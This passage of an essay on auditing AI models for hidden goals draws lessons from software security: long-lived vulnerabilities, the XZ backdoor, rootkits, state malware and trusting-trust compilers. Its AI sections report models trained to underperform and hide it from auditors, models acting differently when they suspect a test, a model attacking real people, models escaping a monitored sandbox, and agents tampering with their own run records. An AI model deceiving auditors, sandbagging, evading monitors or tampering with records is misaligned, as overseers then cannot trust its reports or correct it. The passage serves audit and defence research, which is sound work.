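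A natural goal could be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a short round of extra training on one theme. They cite Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that such training alters a small, readable part of the model's activity. A goal that developed over the whole of training might leave more scattered traces. The planted behaviours are also easy to describe in a sentence, because the researchers began with a description, so an auditor with 10 guesses has a fair chance of hitting on one. A natural goal may have no short description, and an auditor might then find several of its effects without recognising what they have in common.

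Natural goals may also be easier to find than planted ones. The team that built Taylor and colleagues' models was trying to defeat the auditors. This matches the case of a dishonest developer, but it may make the flaw harder to detect than one that arose by accident. The team trained the models directly to underperform, so they could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that underperformed in pursuit of its own goal might work out its plan in text that an auditor could read. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model could instead be harder to catch if it adapted its behaviour to resist the audit.

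The software studies reached conflicting results, but the researchers at least had real faults to compare with planted ones. Auditors have no comparable collection of real hidden goals in AI models.

Until they have one, auditors could plant behaviours in several different ways and base their claims on the lowest success rate, which in AuditBench is 22 percent rather than 58. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend validating tools on many kinds of models, because nobody knows which kind is closest to a future model with a real hidden goal. Even the lowest rate could overstate what auditors would find, since a natural goal could be harder to detect than anything planted so far.

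Auditors could also use the natural behaviours they find while searching for planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, and they note that agents may report these too, which complicates the scoring. Error seeding uses the natural flaws found along the way to estimate how many there are in total. If someone confirmed which of the reported quirks were real, auditors could check whether the tools that are best at finding planted behaviours also find the most natural ones.

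Developers could help by keeping old versions of models that were later found to have unintended behaviours, much as Just and colleagues collected repaired faults. Auditors who had not heard of the discoveries could then examine the old versions, which would give a detection probability for flaws that nobody planted. That figure would probably be too high for natural flaws in general, because the collection would contain only behaviours that somebody had found.

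## Old flaws and backdoors in widely reviewed software

Many known flaws in ordinary software went unnoticed for a long time. Public databases list hundreds of thousands of *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could exploit, and the change history of an open-source program often shows when a programmer introduced one. These records can test the common argument that open-source software is trustworthy because anyone can read the code, so somebody would have noticed any serious problem by now.

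The American programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its best-known form in his 1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, where he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. If the law holds, a program that thousands of people have used and could have inspected for years has passed a search with a high detection probability. Each program below fits that description but had a flaw that could let an attacker steal secrets or take control of a machine.

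| Flaw | Introduced | Disclosed | Who found it, and how | Where the software ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellshock, in the command interpreter Bash | 1989 | September 2014 | A Unix specialist, thinking through how Bash behaves | Most Linux systems and Macs |
| Predictable random numbers in Debian's version of OpenSSL, an encryption library | September 2006 | May 2008 | A Debian developer, who noticed the pattern | Debian and systems built on it, such as Ubuntu |
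| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL itself | December 2011 | April 2014 | A Google engineer and a Finnish testing company, separately | About 17 percent of secure web servers |
| Flaw in sudo, which gives users administrator rights | July 2011 | January 2021 | The security company Qualys, by reading the code | Nearly all Linux systems |
| Flaw in polkit, which also controls such rights | May 2009 | January 2022 | Qualys, by reading the code | All major versions of Linux |

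In two of these cases, people looked at the right lines and did not see the danger. The Debian maintainer who caused the random-number flaw wanted to remove two lines because a memory-checking tool had flagged them. He asked on an OpenSSL mailing list first, and someone replied in favour of the change. Without those lines, keys varied only by a process number with at most 32,768 values, so an attacker could try every possible key of a given type and size. The programmer Ryan Mallon described the odd behaviour behind the polkit flaw in a 2013 blog post but found no way to exploit it.

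A defender of Linus's law could answer that few people were looking. OpenSSL had one full-time developer when Heartbleed became public. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) supports this answer by counting edits to more than a billion lines of open-source code. It assumes that programmers may notice a flaw when they edit the code around it. For several programs, the estimated chance of discovery was 20 percent or less even over many releases, because programmers never edited large parts of the code again.

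So the law may hold for code that many people study closely, but the number of people who could have looked does not measure the chance that someone would find a flaw. Extra reviewers also add little if they overlook the same things, as the chemical laboratories did.

### How long vulnerabilities survive

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) conducted the largest study of this question, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL, and found the change that fixed each one. To estimate when each flaw entered the code, they took a weighted average of the dates on which the repaired lines had last been changed before the fix. They checked this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin people had already identified. Single estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely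 cancelled out, so they reported only averages over at least 20 flaws.

The flaws lasted a mean of 1,501 days, or about four years, and a median of 1,078 days. The mean was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL. Within a project, no type of flaw lasted significantly longer than the others.

Other studies give figures of the same order of magnitude, though they measure somewhat different things. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) puts the median for three encryption libraries at 4.18 years. In *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), the code-hosting company GitHub estimated that a flaw typically goes undetected for 218 weeks (about 4.2 years), but warned that its method probably overstates the time. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) gives averages of 847 to 1,473 days (about 2.3 to 4 years) across several collections of open-source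 packages. The lowest figure comes from *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, which reports only that half of the 3,663 flaws it covers stayed unfixed for more than a year.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaw lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, which means that a flaw's chance of discovery does not depend on its age. With a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, people would find and fix about 22 percent of the remaining flaws each year. If each year of ordinary scrutiny is treated as a search with that detection probability, ten years without a discovery would lower a 10 percent suspicion that a flaw exists to about 1 percent.

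That calculation is too optimistic, because all these studies count only flaws that somebody found. If half of all flaws were undetectable by any existing method, the researchers would still have measured a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, but ten years without a discovery would lower a 10 percent suspicion only to 5.7 percent. Nobody can tell from the lifetimes alone which case is closer to the truth.

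The average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days per year. Because the shape of the curve had not changed, Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that the code was growing older while new flaws arrived as fast as ever than that developers were introducing fewer flaws and clearing out the old ones. They also found that vulnerable code was younger on average than code in general, and that in Chromium the difference was growing, a hopeful sign that the oldest code may be running out of flaws. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, also found that both programs became less vulnerable, with the improvement in the operating system OpenBSD measured over 22 years.

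New tools kept finding old flaws, however. Fuzzers came into wide use on Linux around 2016, and Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of memory errors, their usual target, to rise while fuzzers found the old ones and then to fall. They saw no such pattern. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in Linux's code for USB devices in 2017 and another batch in 2019, and then a different team built a new fuzzer and found more in versions that it described as already extensively fuzzed. (Many bugs that fuzzers find never enter the vulnerability database, so the data may understate what fuzzing achieves.)

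### The XZ Utils backdoor

The flaws described so far were accidents. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had deliberately put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. It would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines over the internet.

One programmer, Lasse Collin, had maintained XZ Utils for years. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In spring 2022, several accounts new to the project complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that his health limited what he could do. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish new versions. In February 2024, after more than two years of mostly ordinary work, Jia Tan published a version that contained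 the backdoor.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident in March 2024. While measuring database performance on a test version of Debian, he noticed that remote logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

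Open source helped here, because Freund could trace the delay through other people's code. But he investigated only because the backdoor was slow, so its early discovery is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a more efficient one. The number of reviewers also mattered little once the attacker had become one of the two people responsible for reviewing the project. An AI company has the same weakness if the people who train a model also decide whether it passes its audit.

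Model auditors could do as Freund did and investigate anomalies that no test was designed to find. He knew how long a login normally takes, so an extra half second stood out. Auditors have less idea of what is normal for a language model, which may behave oddly in many harmless ways, so their best baseline may be an earlier version of the same model.

### What AI models found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Claude Mythos models so they can find vulnerabilities in their own software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own team had used the first of these models. The team gave it a program's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability and let it run experiments, with each copy of the model starting from a different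 file.

The oldest flaw they reported was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. OpenBSD is known for its security, and Shi and colleagues had found it to be improving with age. The model found the bug in a series of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total.

Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so heavily that researchers have written papers on how to fuzz it. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. The program fails only on a video frame divided into far more pieces than any real video uses, so a fuzzer that alters ordinary files is unlikely to produce one. Structural coverage would probably not have exposed the flaw either, because ordinary videos run the same lines of code. The model could find the mistake by reading the code and working out what would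 happen at an extreme value.

Carlini and colleagues also compared models by running each once on the same roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects. Two models from earlier in 2026, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced fewer than 300 crashes in the two mildest categories, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. Yet Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws by February, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Two months later, the Mythos Preview results made a clean result from Opus 4.6 noticeably weaker evidence that code had no flaws.

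In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details. Even if he is right about the other models, the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg had survived years of human review and, in FFmpeg's case, heavy fuzzing.

Many other people are also searching with AI. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the year's count of newly recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which believes researchers found most of them with AI help. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a slightly lower count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A doubling in one year is hard to explain without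 better or more frequent searching, though some of the increase may reflect new code.

Developers have not been able to repair flaws at this rate. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower figure of 217, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted dashboard figures of 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6 percent. By November, the share had risen to 12 percent.

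Checking the reports is slow, and false alarms make it slower. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and rejected 19, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the comparison, but Anthropic also names human review as the bottleneck. More than 31,000 of its candidate flaws have had no outside review, and until someone checks them, they don't show whether a flaw is present. A model auditor whose tool produces thousands of suspicious patterns would face the same backlog.

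### How long a model audit stays valid

Finding no flaws is stronger evidence of their absence when the search method is better at detecting them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. If those rates applied to a program with a 10 percent chance of a flaw, finding nothing would have lowered the chance to about 8 percent with the older models and 1.6 percent with the newer ones. The real improvement may be smaller, because the test uses known flaws, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a model may remember the answers to such tests.

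A better method can also weaken an old negative finding about a program without anyone re-examining that program. Suppose that 100 programs, each with a 10 percent chance of a flaw, pass a search believed to be 95 percent sensitive. Each should then have about a 0.55 percent chance of being flawed. A new tool is then run on 50 of them, picked at random, and finds real flaws in five. The chance that any one of the other 50 is flawed now looks like 10 percent or more, at least as high as before the first search.

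For the same reason, a model audit report should name its tools, their versions, the effort spent and the detection rate measured on planted behaviours. When a new tool appears, auditors can run it on the same planted behaviours and compare its detection rate with the old one. They would need to add new behaviours regularly, since published examples can end up in the training data of the AI models that do the auditing. If the new tool finds a real hidden behaviour in any model that passed the old audit, auditors need to soon re-examine the other models that passed it.

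There is little basis for choosing a fixed expiry date, though one would be simpler. The four-year average for software measures how long flaws lasted under the methods of the time, and auditors have no comparable record for models. A year could be too long if auditing tools improve as quickly as vulnerability search did in 2026. Tools for reading a model's internals may improve more slowly, and in AuditBench they added little to plain conversation. Periodic re-examination avoids having to guess a date, and Anthropic already offers open-source projects repeated scans on this principle.

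A model is easier to re-examine than most physical objects, because a developer can store the exact weights and run next year's tools on them. Re-examination is less useful if the developer has published the weights. After a bad result, the developer can withdraw the model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

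## Malware that hides from its examiner

Malware is software that spies on or damages a computer against its owner's wishes. Unlike the old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, which stayed in place while people searched for them, malware can interfere with the search.

The oldest way to look for malware is to compare files with *signatures*, patterns from malware already analysed. MIT Technology Review's *The Antivirus Era Is Over* (2012) describes how security companies study reports of new malware and keep extending their lists of signatures. Like the scanner in Cohen's example, a signature scan can easily miss new or altered malware.

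To catch new malware, analysts run a suspicious program in a *sandbox*, an isolated test machine, and record which files it changes and which computers it contacts. This works only if the program misbehaves during the test. If they suspect a machine is already infected, they can copy its memory and disk and search the copies for traces, such as a running program nobody can explain.

A scanner running on an infected machine depends on that machine for its information. It normally gets the list of files on the disk from the operating system, through several layers of software. A *rootkit*, which is malware that hides itself by altering the system's own reports, can change one of those layers so that its files are missing from every list. The scanner then examines all the listed files and finds nothing wrong.

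Wang, Beck and colleagues at Microsoft Research infected a machine with Hacker Defender, the most popular Windows rootkit of the time, and ran a commercial antivirus scanner on it (*Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, 2005). The scanner had the right signatures but did not detect the rootkit. Repeating the scan would not have helped, because the rootkit hid the files the scanner needed to check. Against such a rootkit, a scan from inside the machine has a detection probability of zero, so a negative result is no evidence that the machine is clean.

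### Comparing two lists of the same files

GhostBuster, a tool built by Wang and colleagues, looks for signs of hiding rather than for the malware itself.

1. List all the files through the running Windows system, using the same functions as ordinary programs.
2. Restart the machine from a clean CD and list the files on the same disk again. The rootkit is still on the disk, but it isn't running, so it cannot alter this list.
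3. Compare the lists. If a file appears only on the second, something was probably hiding it.

This method, *cross-view* detection, needs no signature and no knowledge of how the rootkit works. *Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Vo and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the tool, concluded that "the best way to hide is not trying to hide".

A quicker version skips the restart and gets its second list by reading the disk's internal index directly, bypassing the software layers that most rootkits alter. It is less reliable because a rootkit with enough privileges could interfere with that reading too.

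Wang and colleagues tested GhostBuster on 12 real programs that hid something, including rootkits, a keylogger and commercial file-hiding products. Ten of them hid files, using six techniques, and GhostBuster exposed the files in every case. The quick file scan took 30 seconds to 7 minutes on seven machines and 38 minutes on an eighth, with no false alarms. The restart version listed a few harmless files, such as logs, that had changed between the two scans. It listed at most two per machine, except on one machine where it listed seven until the researchers turned off a background service.

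Twelve successes in twelve attempts still allow a detection probability as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The writers of those programs had also had little chance to adapt to GhostBuster. They might do so by using the method of a program called FU, which hid a running program by deleting it from the kernel's list of active processes. GhostBuster's standard low-level process scan read that same list, so both views omitted the hidden program. Wang and colleagues needed an advanced mode, which read a different kernel record, to detect it.

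A rootkit could also hide its files from every program except GhostBuster, so that GhostBuster's two lists matched. To prevent this, the researchers ran GhostBuster's code inside other programs, including the antivirus scanner that had missed Hacker Defender. If the rootkit hid its files from the scanner, the comparison exposed it, and if it stopped hiding them, the scanner recognised its signature.

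New malware that doesn't hide its files escapes both checks, because it has no signature yet. GhostBuster also could not find code in the chip that starts the computer, in a video card's memory or inside a legitimate program that was already running. In June 2005 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska wrote an article in response to what she saw as a growing belief that cross-view detection would catch all rootkits. She announced it in a mailing-list post, *Thoughts about Cross-View based Rootkit Detection* (Rutkowska, 2005).

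### Comparing a machine with its own past

An *integrity baseline* is a record of a system made while its owner trusts it. The tool Tripwire stores a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and later looks for differences. This can reveal malware that doesn't try to hide, but software updates also change files, so Wang and colleagues expected many more false alarms than from a cross-view comparison.

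On an infected machine, a rootkit can fool Tripwire, just as it can a virus scanner, by showing it the original files. In the mailing-list discussion *Microsoft GhostBuster Opionions*, Kletnieks (2005) pointed out that users could run Tripwire once on the live system and again from a CD. If the results differ, something on the live system is altering them.

*Measured boot* keeps the record where a rootkit can't easily rewrite it. Each stage of the start-up code computes the hash of the next stage before running it and sends the hash to a security chip. The chip holds a single value, which it updates by the rule

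new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage).

Software that starts later cannot undo an earlier update, and only a restart resets the value. If a rootkit has replaced part of the kernel on the disk, the final value will differ from a clean machine's, and an examiner can check for this difference from another computer. But the value covers only what the machine measured during start-up. It stays the same if malware later breaks into a running program, or if the approved software was flawed from the beginning.

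A hash of an AI model's weights can confirm that the model in use is the one the auditors examined, because even brief further training would change the hash. But the auditors have no trusted earlier copy that would show whether the weights they examined were sound.

### State-made malware found years late

In May 2012 researchers identified Flame, a spying program that infected computers in Iran and other countries. It could record keystrokes, screen contents and microphone audio. CrySyS Lab's *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012), from a university group in Budapest, estimated that Flame had been active for five to eight years or longer. A file with the same name as one of its components had appeared in Europe in December 2007 without raising an alarm.

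Antivirus companies had even collected copies of Flame. Mikko Hypponen (2012), in *On Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame*, admitted that his company, F-Secure, had samples from 2010 and 2011 in its archive. They had arrived through automated reports, and the company's systems had never marked them for closer study. Flame used common database software, which made it look like a business program. Hypponen also thought that its makers had tested it against the leading antivirus products before releasing it. If so, users could not infer from those products' success rates on ordinary malware whether they would detect Flame. An AI developer who can run an auditor's tools before the audit has the same advantage as Flame's makers.

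Hypponen thought it highly likely that similar attacks were already under way. A program called fast16 was then about seven years old, but nobody described it in public for another 14 years. According to The Hacker News (2026), its files date from 2005, somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-checking site, in 2016, and the security company SentinelOne reported on it in April 2026. SentinelOne's *fast16* adds that the name appeared in a leaked list of drivers in 2017. Hackers apparently used the list to avoid interfering with other countries' operations.

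fast16 altered the results of engineering software. Symantec's *Fast16* concludes that its target was simulations of nuclear weapons, because it acted only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an implosion compresses it. It then replaced the true pressure in the uranium core with a lower one, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. An engineer who checked the software on an ordinary problem would have seen correct results.

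Comparing results from different computers might not have helped either. The Hacker News reports that fast16 could spread through a facility so that all the machines there would make equivalent errors. Unless an operator overrode the setting, fast16 did not spread to machines where it found common security products.

SecurityWeek's *Advanced ‘StripedFly’ Malware With 1 Million Infections Shows Similarities to NSA-Linked Tools* reports that StripedFly infected more than a million devices over five years while passing as a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses other people's computers to earn digital money. A model auditor could make a similar mistake by accepting a harmless explanation for a strange pattern.

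These cases show that malware can stay hidden for years, but not how often it does, because the best-hidden programs may still be undiscovered.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures from the break-ins it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median *dwell time*, the time from break-in to discovery, of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. They installed it on devices such as network appliances, which usually can't run security software.

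These medians, like the lifetimes of software flaws, leave out whatever nobody found, so they underestimate the median for all intrusions. If, for each intrusion in Mandiant's data, there were another that nobody will ever discover, the median for the whole group would be longer than the longest dwell time Mandiant has recorded. The bias is probably larger for espionage than for ransomware, because criminals who demand a ransom have to make themselves known.

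Mandiant's cases come from organisations that called in its investigators, so they are also not a random sample of detected intrusions. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If an intruder arrived 400 days ago, those logs cannot show how the break-in began, and investigators may date it too late.

Dwell time can rise because searching has improved, since finding a two-year-old intrusion raises the average. Mandiant (2026) links the rise from 11 to 14 days to the number of long-hidden intrusions among its cases. Intruders may have become better at hiding, or investigators may have found more of those already hiding. Kutscher also reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent, so detection inside organisations seems to have improved.

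### Rebuilding instead of proving

Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up, and that the devices it infects keep few traces. To prove such a machine clean, investigators would have to search every place malware could be, including places their tools can barely read. Responders therefore often erase a compromised machine and reinstall its software from trusted media, so they no longer need to know whether the old system contained a rootkit.

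This means the replacement must be shown to be clean instead. If an intruder has been present for 400 days, every backup from the past year may be compromised. The installer could be compromised too, which is one reason for reproducible builds, where independent parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs. Malicious code in a start-up chip can survive when the disk is erased, and an intruder with a stolen password can come back.

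The closest equivalent for a model is to return to an earlier version or train a new one from scratch. An earlier version should be enough if the problem came from a short, identifiable round of training, as it did in AuditBench. If a hidden goal developed throughout training, there may be no earlier version that is both clean and useful.

Training a model from scratch costs far more than reinstalling an operating system, and it may not remove the cause of a hidden goal. Reinstalling works because the malware was never part of the original software. But a hidden goal that arose from the training data or the rewards could come back if the developer reused them, so the developer would first have to work out what to change.

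Data written by the suspect model would also need replacing, like a contaminated backup. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning.

Even so, replacing the model could make sense when auditors find disturbing evidence they cannot explain. The developer could retrain with different data and rewards instead of spending months trying to prove the old model safe, though the new model would also need an audit.

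### Models that suspect a test

Malware can check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing suspicious until it is out. Some AI models now show signs of recognising tests too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one test before release.

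A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. But if it raises the possibility in 960 of 1,000 runs, auditors have only 40 others to compare, and 40 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested could substantially change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and the comparison used one artificial task, so it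 doesn't show how large the effect is elsewhere.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. During an AISI test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because it may be a response to the test.

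AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

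According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own run records, which is the closest parallel to a rootkit. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, but Pachocki and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They mention actions and activations as other things to monitor.

### Whether activations give a second view

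An auditor could treat a model's answers as the list from the running system and its activations as the list from the clean CD. The comparison is partly right, because the auditor's own software copies the activations and the model cannot edit the copy unless it is an agent with access to the machine that stores it.

Anthropic already checks a model's activations for suspicion of being tested that the model may not express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Transcripts scored at least 6 in 43 percent of cases for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how far the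 awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic could measure this by using steering to weaken the activation pattern for test awareness and running the same tests again.

GhostBuster compared two lists of the same files, so almost any difference meant that something was hiding. Nobody can make two such lists of a model's goals. The auditor has to interpret the model's activations, and when the activations seem to contradict the model's answer, the interpretation may be wrong. A cross-view check on a model will therefore raise more false alarms than GhostBuster did.

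Both views also come from the same run, so a goal that becomes active only outside tests may not show up in either. The weights must contain whatever produces the goal, just as a disk contains a rootkit that isn't running, but no tool can list what the weights contain.

The views can also fail together, as they did with FU. If a developer trains a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the training may have changed only the pattern the probe measures. In AuditBench, internal tools exposed one bias that conversation usually missed, but they did not help with the models trained most strongly not to confess.

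If the model under audit has learned to conceal something, a tool built from a copy of that model to describe its activations might leave out the same thing. An auditor could check by having an unrelated model describe the same activations, if it can be trained to read them.

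## Checking the inspection tools: compilers that carry hidden code

Using a second, unrelated model to read activations helps only if it does not have the same fault as the first. Programmers have long had the same worry about compilers. They write and review software as source code, but a computer runs the *binary*, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. If the compiler adds code of its own, reviewers will not find it by reading the source.

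Ken Thompson, who helped create the operating system Unix, described such a compiler in his lecture accepting the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) combined three ideas.

1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source, along with any amount of extra material.
2. A compiler can retain something that its source no longer states. The Unix compiler for the language C is itself a C program. To teach it that "\v" stands for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new binary understands "\v", so the programmer can now replace the 11 with "\v". The number has gone from the source, but each new version of the compiler still gets it from the version before.
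3. A compiler can recognise what it is compiling. Thompson's added a secret password to the Unix login program. When it compiled a new compiler, it added both pieces of hidden code to that too.

After compiling and installing this version once, the attacker can delete both tricks from the source. Anyone who distrusts the compiler and rebuilds it from the clean source gets the hidden code back, because the old compiler reinserts it. This is called the *trusting-trust attack*. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted software safe to use.

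Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system, but could not identify the document. Karger and Schell (1974) had pointed out in *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* that a back door inserted into a program's binary does not appear in its source code, but that recompiling the program removes it. A back door in the compiler would let other back doors survive even if someone recompiled the entire system.

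*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Thompson also tried the attack on real users, though he never released the compiler to outsiders. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte at every recompilation. The users noticed this growth, which a compiler without the bug would not have shown, and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying stopped working. Thompson is not sure they ever realised what was going on.

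Attackers can do a lot of damage with a simpler version. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to the apps they built. One security company put the number of affected apps at over 4,000.

### Compiling the compiler twice

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a way to detect the attack, based on a few sentences that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. *Diverse double-compiling* (DDC) checks the suspect compiler against a second, unrelated one. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have been built by compiling its own source with an earlier build of the same source. An examiner takes these steps:

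1. Compile the suspect's source with the suspect itself, and check that the output is identical to the suspect binary. This shows that the examiner can repeat the original build. It doesn't show that the compiler is clean, because one with Thompson's hidden code would pass.
2. Compile the same source with the unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler, called stage 1. Its binary will differ from the suspect's, since two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions, but it should behave as the source says.
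3. Use stage 1 to compile the same source again. The result is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

If the suspect is clean, the compiler that built it and stage 1 both implement the same source code, so they produce the same output from the same input. If the suspect contains hidden code, that code is missing from the source. The unrelated compiler does not add it to stage 1, and stage 1 does not add it to stage 2, so stage 2 does not match the suspect.

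For this to work, the compiler that the source describes must always give the same output for the same input. The unrelated compiler must translate this source correctly and contain no hidden trap that affects it, but it may be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect this job. The examiner also has to trust the machine and the comparison tool. To defeat the check, an attacker must corrupt both compilers, but the examiner can choose the second one after the attack or write a new one.

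Wheeler proved with an automatic prover that, under these conditions, a match means the suspect binary corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read the source, which may contain malicious code or ordinary mistakes. In 2016, for example, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code to their programs that reported how the programs were used. Wheeler notes that DDC usually could not detect this, because a compiler that adds such code can still match its own source.

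### Wheeler's trials

Wheeler tried DDC on two small compilers for the language Lisp, one clean and one containing a trusting-trust attack. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source, so simply rebuilding them would not have exposed the attack. The DDC result matched the clean compiler but not the corrupted one. When Wheeler compared the binaries, the difference was code that looked for the login program.

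The method also flagged clean compilers. The first comparison for tcc, a small C compiler, failed for two reasons. A bug made tcc use needlessly long forms of some instructions. The compiler also stored 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two bytes, whose contents then depended on the environment. Wheeler worked around both problems and got an exact match.

GCC, the C compiler used on most Linux systems, took much longer to check. Wheeler used an Intel compiler as the unrelated one, and again the results differed. He eventually found that GCC's build procedure was copying one library from the first stage into the second instead of rebuilding it, contrary to GCC's own instructions, so the final binary mixed the work of two compilers. Once Wheeler forced a full rebuild, the two versions of GCC were identical.

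So a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, though a patient examiner can trace its cause. A match is much stronger evidence against one, because two large binaries won't agree in every bit by chance. But the trials included only one corrupted compiler, so confidence that DDC would catch others depends on the proof and on how well its conditions hold.

### Reproducible builds and small seeds

Wheeler first hoped to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux system, but Fedora had not recorded enough information for anyone to recreate the binary exactly. Linux developers have since done much work on reproducible builds, which depend on such records.

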